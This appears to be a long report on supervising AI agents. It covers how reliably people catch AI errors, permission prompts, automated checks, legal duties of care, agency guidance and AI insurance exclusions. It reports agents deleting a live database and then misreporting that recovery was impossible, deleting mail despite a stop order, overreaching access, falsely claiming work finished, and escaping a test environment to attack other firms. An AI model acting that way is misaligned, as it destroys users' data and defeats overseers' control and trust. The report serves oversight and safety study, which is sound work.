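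The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have scored by guessing. They were equally confident in their judgments of both, at around four out of five.

Kaufman and colleagues give an example of how such an error can go unnoticed. A function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The AI's assertion should only avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skips all pairs with equal values. It therefore raises a false alarm when the same number appears twice, even though two equal numbers are as close as possible. A reader who compares the assertion with the description phrase by phrase may well think they match.

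The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were old by 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the experiment measured how well people recognise mistakes, and there is no obvious reason why that should have improved.

Giving the reviewer an AI assistant does not necessarily help. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review. According to the summary of the evidence in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), AI-written reviews led experts to find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

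People say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they become part of a project. About 61% said they wanted more evidence before approving a change written by AI. The share who would block a change while they still had doubts was 19% for human-written code and 44% for AI-written code.

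Experiments give mixed evidence on whether an AI label has this effect. Rahman and colleagues describe two small experiments with students in which the label had some effect. In one, reviewers accepted changes labelled as machine-written slightly less often. In the other, people who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking. Two other experiments found no such effect. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision, and labelling it as AI-written made no statistically supported difference. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), an AI label did not bias reviewers' ratings, although the author's job title did. People may still behave differently on their own projects, where they will have to live with the result.

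*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. About 61% received no review. By the paper's counts, a person took part in reviewing 16% of the total, and AI alone reviewed the other 23% or so. Many of these projects may review very little of anything, so the low rate of human review isn't necessarily a sign of neglect. In projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones.

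People did review AI-written changes differently from human-written ones. In those shared projects, about 26% of their comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% of their comments on human-written changes. Telling an agent to fix a failed test is useful, but it isn't the same as judging whether the change is sound.

### Approving an agent's actions

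Code review normally happens before a change goes live, but an agent can do damage earlier, while it is still writing the code. For example, it can run a command that deletes a folder, and the finished code may show no trace of it. Many coding agents can therefore stop and ask permission before each action.

The AI company Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers to measure how well human checking works (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic, 2026). The testers worked with the agent in a test environment without knowing what the researchers were measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

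Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check, a separate AI system that examines each action before it runs, blocked it in 937 cases (89%). The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

The human testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. If people and software tended to miss different things, the testers should have caught about 16. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the automated check alone.

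Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it used the findings to justify letting its agent run with fewer interruptions. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and some may have guessed that nothing in a test environment could break. An engineer looking at a live alarm database would probably pay more attention, but this is unlikely to account for the whole gap between 14% and 89%.

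People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach.

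The result was probably better because the session was short, each action came with a plain-language description, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. In real work, a reviewer may see hundreds of harmless requests for each bad one. The difference between the two tasks probably also mattered, because a participant might have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the assistant tried to buy, while nobody wants a destructive command.

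Yan also let one group write rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. This group blocked less overreach than those who decided on every action case by case. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach the assistant asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in every group reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control is poor evidence of actual control.

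### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Users may have stopped reading the requests, or the agent may rarely ask to do anything wrong.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are reviewing requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are harmful. An excellent reviewer who stops nine of the ten, and nothing else, approves 99.1% of the requests, while someone who never reads them approves 100%. The useful figure is the share of *harmful* requests that a person approves. Researchers can measure it only by planting harmful requests, as Anthropic did, or by establishing afterwards which requests were harmful.

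Earlier data from Anthropic supports the more favourable reading. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

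This is plausible, and watching an agent may be a better use of a person's time than clicking to approve its actions. But people most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was that the agent was about to do something dangerous. The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same figures as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

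Independent surveys give a mixed picture of how closely people read. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, put questions about permission requests to 107 software practitioners:

- 48% said they read the requests carefully;
- 34% said they skimmed them;
- 21% said they approved by default;
- 34% said they had become less careful over time.

About 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. That is a sensible way to ration attention if they really do it, but the testers who approved plainly dangerous commands might have described their own habits in much the same way.

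Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who reviewed an agent's code carefully did not reliably review its actions carefully. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who gave agents more freedom did not check them more closely.

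Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Those who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, were more likely than others to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%). Heavy users may hear about more incidents, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. The survey sample was not representative, and the survey cannot establish what caused these differences. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a water utility's staff will be careful because the stakes are high.

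### Agents that damaged real systems

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes during a freeze, but it could still change the live data because nothing outside the agent enforced the freeze. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored.

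Yan describes a similar case involving email. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking and did not stop when she told it to. The agent had permission to delete mail, and the only approval gate was a sentence in its instructions. She was watching and noticed the problem at once, but had no quick way to enforce a stop through the conversation.

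In both cases the user had asked for the right thing but lacked a control that worked whether or not the agent followed instructions, such as read-only access or a separate program that held each deletion until a person confirmed it. Without such a control, backups the agent can't reach can still limit the damage, as they did for PocketOS.

Anthropic reports some near misses among its own staff in which such a control worked. In one, an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated check blocked both actions before they took effect. A company choosing examples for a product announcement will naturally pick successes,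 so these examples are weak evidence of how often the check fails.

### Whether reviewers mainly absorb blame

Some critics think that making a person approve a machine's work can do more harm than good. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Like Htin's "liability sponge", this person takes the blame and protects the organisations behind the system.

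Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, published a study in 2022 of 41 policies that required human oversight. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies then make faulty systems look acceptable.

Applied to AI agents, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People miss most of the errors of a system that usually works.
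2. An organisation can add a human approver cheaply, without making the system any safer.
3. After an accident, the record shows that this person approved the harmful step.
4. The approver therefore takes the blame, and the organisation has less reason to fix the system.

If the utility's manager had required the engineer to approve each of 10,000 database changes, the engineer would probably have clicked through them, including the ones that removed the thresholds. The log would then have recorded the engineer's approval of every change, although the manager had designed a task hardly anyone could do well.

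The usual objection to premise 1 is that well-designed review works, and the premise is indeed too strong as a general claim. Yan's participants blocked most of the overreach when they judged a few clearly described actions one by one. Lawyers who look up every citation in a brief catch nearly all the invented ones. Even at Hartford, people on site noticed that the roof was sagging too much. The engineers dismissed the finding, which was a failure to respond to the problem rather than to detect it.

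Premise 4 also depends on how courts and employers respond. Negligence law can hold the manager and the utility responsible for a bad system of work, so the inquiry need not stop at the engineer's click. In practice, though, the click is easier to prove than the poor design of the task, which an expert has to explain.

Green would let an agency rely on human oversight only after it shows evidence that the proposed form works. That seems the right response to both sides. On present evidence, a permission prompt that appears hundreds of times a day would fail this test, though a short check that has been tested on known errors might pass.

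### Checks that the evidence favours

The best-supported check uses a different method from the agent's. For example, an engineer can count the pumping stations in the old database and compare each threshold with the new one, without relying on anything the agent reported. Such checks are needed because 41% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often had agents report work as finished when parts were missing or broken. Yet only 38% relied on automated tests when reviewing an agent's code. A test written by the same agent is less independent, since it may repeat the agent's misunderstanding.

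For recognisably dangerous actions, such as mass deletion, automated blocking looks better than repeated approval prompts. Besides its experiment, Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in and an AI model graded the harm. Even after improvements, the automated check missed 7% of the deliberately difficult cases that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, used to attack it.

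An automated check may also miss errors that take local knowledge to spot. It can detect a command that deletes a table, but it may not detect that a blank field in one column will leave a street unprotected from flooding. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Human attention is probably more useful when an agent presents its plan than when it asks about each command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Part of the gap must exist because plans contain more to disagree with, so it does not prove that people read plans more carefully. But a plan comes before any damage is done, there is only one to review, and it is written at a level where a person's knowledge of the job is useful. An engineer who reads "recreate the table without columns the new server does not support" has a fair chance of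 asking which columns those are.

Reviewers should be given small, concrete things to check. Singh and colleagues found that people accepted more incorrect revisions when the surrounding code was complex. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of old and new code were less likely to approve four risky types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. This may be because careful people are more likely both to inspect comparisons and to scrutinize risky actions. Still, a comparison shows the actual changes rather than the agent's account of them.

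Explanations written by an AI do not reliably improve human checking. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, adding a comment that described the assertion did not improve programmers' judgement overall. Programmers were less accurate with misleading comments than with accurate ones, and low-quality comments made them more confident than having no comment.

None of these results gives a catch rate for a particular reviewer on a particular job, but an organisation can measure one by planting errors in a rehearsal. If the utility removed five thresholds from a copy of the database and its reviewer found only one, the manager would know before the migration not to rely on the review.

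## A reasonable practitioner standard for supervising agents

Before giving an AI agent a risky job, a careful person could test a reviewer on planted errors. The codes, licensing rules and negligence cases support other precautions. Together, these precautions form a fairly short list of duties that describes the care a competent practitioner would take in choosing, limiting, checking and stopping an agent. The list is a synthesis that no court, licensing board or professional society has adopted as a whole, and a judge could reject any part of it.

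### The nine duties

1. Know the task and the agent's limits. ACM's principle 2.6 requires people to judge whether they have the skills for a job before accepting it. Section 307 of the Restatement of Torts makes it negligent to use a thing that one should know is unfit and dangerous.
2. Limit the agent's access to what the task needs. Clause 3.14 of the Software Engineering Code requires people to maintain the integrity of data, and withholding access usually costs so little that the Hand formula would require it.
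3. Prefer reversible steps. ACM's principle 1.2 requires people to undo unintended harm as far as they can, which may be impossible without a backup.
4. Place approval gates before serious steps. North Carolina's rule on responsible charge requires engineers to use their authority while the work is still developing, and ACM's principle 2.5 requires frequent reassessment of unpredictable systems.
5. Check results independently. Clause 1.03 of the Software Engineering Code requires a well-founded belief that software is safe before anyone approves it, and courts have penalised lawyers who filed AI output unchecked.
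6. Be able to stop the agent. Section 414 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts makes people liable if they keep control of a contractor's work and use it carelessly. In *Carroll Towing*, the barge's owner bore part of the loss because nobody was aboard to notice the leak.
7. Keep records. North Carolina puts the burden on engineers to prove that they had responsible charge.
8. Disclose the agent's use and known problems where you owe it. The main sources are ACM's principle 1.3 and the Newfoundland guideline on AI.
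9. Repair and report harm. ACM's principle 1.2 and clause 6.08 of the Software Engineering Code both require this.

Some of these duties have firmer legal support than others. A negligence claim could be based on any of the first six, whether or not the engineer belongs to a society or holds a licence, although courts would have to extend section 414 from human contractors to software. North Carolina's duty to keep records binds only licensees. Disclosure to clients is the most disputed duty, since NSPE found no general obligation to tell them about AI use.

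In the neighbours' case, a missing log would matter mainly as evidence, because it would not have caused the flood. But the engineer could have contributed to the flood by not disclosing earlier deletions they knew about, if the manager would have refused to approve the agent after hearing of them.

### How the list compares with published guidance

Three documents from 2026 give organisations general advice on agents:

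- Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. CISA (2026), the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, announced it on 1 May.
- IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.
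- The Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile is a 67-page document that the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published in February. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes its contents.

All three recommend giving agents the least access they need, having a person review high-risk actions, logging what agents do and keeping a way to shut them down. That covers most of the first seven duties. They also add practical details that the codes lack.

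The six agencies advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that judges which deletions are serious enough to need approval can proceed without it. The agencies also recommend preventing agents from writing to their own logs and requiring a person's approval before any log is deleted. IMDA prefers controls outside the agent, such as read-only access, to instructions in a prompt. It would also block an action by default when nobody is available to approve it.

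A review gate also needs a suitable reviewer. The George Mason University policy brief *Agentic AI* (GMU CARE, 2026) argues that organisations should decide in advance what triggers a review, what information the reviewer needs, what authority they have and what happens if they are away. Reviewers often lack the time, context or authority to use their judgement.

The Berkeley profile gives the most guidance on stopping agents. It combines automatic shutdowns, for instance when an agent tries to access data outside its authorised scope, with a manual method as a last resort. Neither is enough for a database migration, because an agent that stops halfway may leave only some records converted. The engineer also needs a tested way to return to the old system.

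The documents differ most on which jobs an agent should do. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice after an incident in August. Read literally, this advice rules out the alarm migration, however carefully the engineer plans it. Yet the joint guidance also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions such as deleting critical records, which an agent on a low-risk task should not be attempting. The agencies may intend these approvals partly as a safeguard, since they also want to keep agents from drifting into riskier work.

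IMDA sets no such limit and lets each organisation decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. This seems better, because a blanket rule would exclude even jobs where the agent works on a copy and cannot touch the live system.

The Berkeley profile grades agents by autonomy, from L0, where a person has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at the top two levels need emergency shutdown, full activity logs and role-based permissions. But autonomy is only part of the risk. An agent that runs freely in a test folder may be much safer than one that asks permission for each change to a live alarm system, because people often approve requests without reading them.

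None of the three appears to settle how many changes a reviewer should inspect, what error rate is acceptable or how many agents one person can supervise. An engineer can read a vendor's claims about an agent's reliability but has no agreed scale for comparing it with another agent's. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), banks, vendors, assessors and regulators each use their own vocabulary for reliability, and the model-risk guidance that US banking agencies issued in April 2026 leaves agents out.

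The documents also don't settle who is liable. The six agencies state that their guidance is not legal advice and accept no responsibility for losses from relying on it. Following IMDA's framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A lawyer could still offer either document in court as evidence that a precaution was known and available. The law firm Crowell & Moring seems to have something like this in mind when it advises organisations, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), to "build defensible records of risk mitigation".

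### Grading the duties

The care a practitioner owes when supervising an agent should increase with the worst harm the agent could plausibly do and with the difficulty of undoing it. Having an agent rename files therefore requires less care than having it work on a flood alarm.

Whether a step is reversible depends on time as well as on backups. Somebody can undo a mistake before it hurts anyone only if

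time to notice + time to repair < time until harm

The deletion at the water utility was irreversible in practice. A backup might have restored the thresholds in minutes, but the pump failed a few hours after the agent deleted them, and nobody was going to look until morning.

| Worst plausible harm | Somebody could undo it in time | Nobody could undo it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: inconvenience or a small cost | The agent renames files in a folder with a backup. Limit it to that folder and look at a few files afterwards. | The agent emails meeting notices to contractors. Approve the wording and the recipients once, before it sends anything. |
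| Serious: a large cost or the loss of important data | The agent changes the billing software, and staff can restore the old version before any bills go out. Run tests that the agent did not write and compare a sample of bills. | The agent pays suppliers. Use separate software to match every invoice to an order, and have a person approve large payments. |
| Grave: danger to people or their homes | The agent fills a new alarm database while the old one still runs the alarms. Rehearse the job, compare every threshold and have a second person approve the switch. | The agent works on the chlorine dose in drinking water. Let it propose a change, and have a qualified operator check the change and make it. |

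The grade depends on both what the engineer asked the agent to do and what the agent's access allows it to do. An agent that is supposed to rename files but could also delete the billing records belongs in the middle row. Reducing its access is often the easiest way to lower the grade.

IMDA describes a similar scheme at Dayos, which makes business automation software. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on its severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a selection of them. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

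Dayos treats requests for access as fully reversible, which seems too generous. If the agent mistakenly gives someone access to a confidential file, an engineer can withdraw the access but cannot undo any copying that has already happened. The user who made the request is also the one who confirms the agent's action, and has no reason to object to getting too much access.

### The water-utility example under the standard

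The alarm migration belongs in the bottom row of the table, but the engineer treated it like a job in the top row.

Under the standard, the engineer would first read the developer's documentation and rehearse the migration on a copy of the database. The engineer would then do a count and find that thresholds were missing. The engineer could tell the agent how to handle them, or write an ordinary program for that part. The manager would hear about the problem before approving the real migration.

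For the real migration, the agent would get read-only access to the old database and write access only to the new one. The old server would keep running the alarms, so a mistake on the new one could not silence them. In the morning, the engineer would compare every station's threshold on the two servers, using a script the agent had not written. A colleague who knows the pumping stations would review the results and approve the switch. Somebody would stay on call for the first few nights, with instructions for switching back.

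With these measures in place, the engineer doesn't need to stay up and watch the agent, because it can no longer reach anything important overnight. Leaving the old server in control until the comparison was complete would probably have prevented the flood even without the other measures.

In the careful version of the story, the engineer checked a large sample of records by hand and missed one wrong conversion from feet to metres. The jury found that reasonable. The standard would be stricter if the old records labelled their units, because a short script could convert and compare all of them with little effort. If the labels were missing, somebody would have to look up each doubtful station in the site surveys, so a sample might be enough, at least for a utility with thousands of records.

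### One person directing dozens of agents

Suppose an engineer directs 40 agents, and each asks for approval 15 times a day. If the engineer spent eight hours doing nothing but reviewing these 600 requests, they would have 48 seconds for each.

It is better to start from the time available. Suppose the engineer has T minutes a day for review, each agent reaches g serious gates a day, and a proper review takes m minutes. The most agents the engineer can supervise is

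N = T / (g × m)

An engineer with four hours for review can direct at most 12 agents if each agent has two serious gates and each gate takes ten minutes to review. The engineer could direct more by giving agents jobs with fewer serious steps, but not by hurrying the reviews. The chief engineer in NSPE's Case 86-2 had much the same problem.

IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. The Berkeley profile proposes automated monitoring for routine actions, human review for anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee for the most critical ones. This division fits the evidence that automated checks catch plainly dangerous commands more often than tired people do. It also reserves human attention for decisions where knowledge of the job matters.

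The formula leaves out the danger that 40 copies of the same agent will all make the same mistake. If their jobs are similar, the engineer should let one finish and check its work before starting the other 39.

The engineer also has to know which agent did what. In July 2026, roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. According to GMU CARE, OpenAI took about ten days to connect the break-in to its own models. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Without one, the person responsible for an agent may not know that it needs to be stopped.

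### Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent can pass part of its job to other agents, sometimes without the engineer noticing. Each agent may have its own access and log, which makes it harder to work out afterwards where a mistake began.

The six agencies advise against letting agents delegate without approval, and recommend that any delegation have an expiry time and a recorded chain of who granted what. IMDA adds that people should not give an agent more authority than they have, and that an agent's authority should generally not be transferable. It acknowledges that current identity systems do not easily handle agents that create sub-agents. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, written for Australian government bodies, extends monitoring to agents and tools in outside companies' systems.

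The simplest rule is to treat the whole chain as one agent. If the first agent may not delete alarm records, neither may any agent it creates. The gate has to protect the database itself, because a gate that only stops the first agent won't stop a second one that has the password. The engineer who allowed the delegation should take as much care over the chain as over a single agent. If the product created sub-agents without notifying anyone, its developer should bear more of the responsibility.

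Agents can also check one another. The six agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person join them in approving high-stakes ones. But agents built on the same model may miss the same errors, just as rerunning the Sleipner designers' program would have repeated its error. Agents that read the same mistaken instructions would have the same problem. Agreement between agents is more reliable if they use different models and each starts from the original data instead of the first agent's report.

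### Output too long to read

Reading every line is a poor way to check some kinds of work. Mathematicians can instead use Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean, which dates from 2013, reduces the need for repeated manual checking.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It had put its results fully into Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Proofs in Lean can be far too long to read. A person reading one line a second without stopping would need almost four months to read a proof of ten million lines.

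Nobody has to read the whole proof, because Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, that its definitions are right and that the proof does not rely on extra assumptions. The formal statement is far shorter than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported writing a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers.

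An engineer can meet the duty to check results in the same way, by reading the specification and letting a reliable checker deal with the rest. For the alarm database, the specification could be one line. For every station s,

new(s) = c(s) × old(s)

where old(s) and new(s) are the thresholds in the two databases, and c(s) is 0.3048 if the old figure is in feet and 1 if it is in metres. The engineer does not even need a proof, because a script can test every station. That check is better than reading, since it does not get bored.

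A machine-checked proof about software or a structure usually concerns a model of it, and the model may be wrong. This limit matters more in engineering than in mathematics. For example, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, used Lean to model Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. They proved that certain security properties hold in every case the model covers. They then checked whether the model matched the real software by giving both the same inputs and comparing the results, which could not rule out a mismatch on inputs they didn't try.

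At Hartford, even a perfect proof that the modelled roof would stand would not have shown that the real roof was safe, because the model contained braces that the real roof lacked. Similarly, checking against the alarm specification can confirm that the agent copied 3.2 metres correctly, but somebody who knows the station has to judge whether 3.2 metres is the right level there.

### An agent more accurate than its reviewer

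The Berkeley profile warns that agents may come to know more than the people who oversee them. In that case, human review can make the results worse.

Suppose the agent is wrong in a fraction e of cases. A reviewer corrects a fraction c of its errors but also "corrects" a fraction f of its right answers. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

If an agent is wrong 1% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but makes 1% of its right answers wrong, the review raises the error rate from 1% to 1.49%. An employer that required this review for safety would make the work less safe.

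A reviewer who disagrees with an agent could call for a test or a second opinion instead of overruling it. If an engineer doubts an agent's pipe size, rerunning the hydraulic model is better than relying on either one's judgment. People still have to decide what the job is for and which mistakes would be intolerable. An agent that is right 99% of the time may be a bad choice if its errors are the kind that flood homes.

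Licensing may prevent an engineer from sealing an agent's design even when it is probably better than their own. In Case 98-3, NSPE's ethics board objected to an engineer who relied on a CD-ROM for designs he was not competent to produce, and North Carolina expects licensees to be able to reproduce AI output without AI. Losing better designs is a real drawback, but the restriction seems justified for now where the only evidence for a design is the agent's average record. The case for it is weaker when an independent test can confirm the particular design.

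### No time to review

If a manager tells an engineer to finish the migration by morning and refuses to allow time for the comparison, the engineer has options short of refusing. They could migrate the data but keep the old server as the primary, or ask for a much shorter check, such as a count of the thresholds. They should also tell the manager in writing what could go wrong.

If the manager still insists on switching servers without a check, the engineer should decline to approve the switch. Clause 5.11 of the Software Engineering Code bars managers from asking engineers to do anything inconsistent with the Code, and a licensed engineer may not seal work without having responsible charge of it. Neither rule guarantees that the engineer will keep the job. IEEE may support a member whose livelihood is at risk, but this support is worth much less than a salary.

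An engineer who gives in and makes the switch is in a weak but not hopeless position. A jury would consider what a reasonable person could have done under those orders, and the written warning would show both that the engineer had objected and that the engineer knew the danger. The warning would be very damaging to the manager and the utility, since they chose to save an hour on a flood alarm after being told the risk.

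The engineer should not record a review that did not happen, whatever the pressure. Doing so would mislead the control-room staff who rely on the result, and it would turn poor judgement into dishonesty.

### Hindsight, cost and obsolescence

Critics could object that the standard judges engineers in hindsight. After any accident, a lawyer can find a place where another gate would have helped, and the accident itself will make the engineer's choice of grade look wrong. Engineers can partly answer this objection by recording the grade and their reasons for it before the job starts. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes a profile for each deployment that sets out what an agent has authority to do, and a few lines on severity and reversibility would fit into it. A jury could then consider whether the grade was sensible given what the engineer knew at the time.

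The objection holds for older cases. Some items on the list are based largely on accidents and guidance from 2025 and 2026, and it would be unfair to expect someone who delegated a job in 2024 to have learned from them. The earlier date would not excuse a missing backup, though, because working without one was careless long before anyone used agents.

A second objection is that all this checking costs more than the agents save. The Hand formula rules that out in principle, but nobody knows the figures precisely, and a nervous employer may demand far too much checking. In one mildly encouraging example, Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees by replacing its old IT support system with an agent, while keeping engineers in charge of the riskier requests. But that figure does not appear to include the cost of the engineers' reviews.

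If checking an agent's work takes more effort than the agent saves, the engineer should usually do the job another way. IMDA notes that some tasks suit an ordinary program with fixed steps better than an agent, and many database migrations are probably among them. But the engineer must apply the same test to the alternative. If a tired colleague makes more mistakes than the agent, it would make no sense to require a full comparison of the agent's work and none of the colleague's.

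The standard could also soon be out of date. Singapore's government launched its framework on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA had revised it by May. Rules that name particular tools or fix a number of approvals would become outdated quickly. The nine duties avoid this by describing results. For example, a practitioner could use a proof checker to meet the duty to "check independently", but not to meet a rule to "read every line".

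How much care each duty requires will still change. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and then expand agents' autonomy and access. Dayos plans to reconsider the jobs it keeps from its agent as safeguards improve. A team could likewise move a job to lighter checks after a long run of good results, and move it back when the developer changes the model. Approval gates may become rarer as agents improve, but limits on access may not, because a more capable agent can do more damage with the same password.

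## How such a standard would change the way agents are deployed

No institution has adopted all nine duties, so their effect on practice can mostly only be predicted. Courts, insurers, clients, employers and licensing boards could each make some of them routine. Several of these groups have already begun to change how people use AI, though not always in ways that reward careful supervision.

| Route | Who changes what | Position in early December 2026 |
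|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts make careless users pay, and other firms adjust to avoid the same result | Predicted: there is no negligence judgment on an agent's actions yet |
| Insurance | Insurers choose which AI losses to cover and what to charge | Observed: new exclusions. Predicted: cheaper cover for firms that supervise agents well |
| Client contracts | Clients set conditions on a supplier's use of AI | Observed, but only in a few interviewees' accounts |
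| Employers' rules | Managers decide what agents may reach and who approves their work | Observed at OpenAI, disputed at Amazon |
| Board discipline | Licensing boards penalise engineers who seal work they did not control | Observed: guidelines. Predicted: penalties |

### Lawsuits

If the neighbours won their case, lawyers for other utilities would tell their clients to do whatever this utility had failed to do. Medicine offers some evidence that professionals respond to changes in legal standards. American courts once judged doctors by local practice, but many states later switched to a national standard. Michael Frakes found in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013) that after a switch, the gap between a state's use of various procedures and the national rate shrank by 30% to 50%. However, people who supervise agents lack the kind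 of established national practice that doctors could copy.

AI lawsuits increased by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Most AI cases so far have concerned issues such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, so they offer little guidance on how closely to watch an agent.

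The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, is more relevant. It concerns the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs of escapes.

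The state's claims are based on unfair competition and public nuisance law, so the case will not directly settle what reasonable care means in negligence. But the state is seeking a court order as well as penalties, and an order could require particular safeguards. A negligence judgment would only require OpenAI to pay damages, leaving the company to decide what to change.

### Insurance terms

The utility's insurer might well pay the neighbours. Until recently, most liability policies did not mention AI, so insurers covered AI losses by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this with the early years of hacking, when ordinary policies turned out to cover data breaches that insurers had never factored into their premiums. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

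In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability coverage for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including code, and most current agents would fit that definition.

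The water utility and its insurer would probably disagree about this wording. The insurer would point out that an AI agent deleted the alarm thresholds. The utility would reply that a broken pump flooded the homes, and that the agent only removed a warning. Nobody yet knows how courts will read the new forms.

The insurer Berkley has written an AI exclusion it calls "absolute" for some types of insurance, including errors and omissions insurance, which a software contractor would normally rely on. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion extends to claims about a firm's AI policies and procedures, and about its failure to notice content that a third party made with AI. Even excellent written rules for supervising agents would therefore not get a contractor cover under such a policy.

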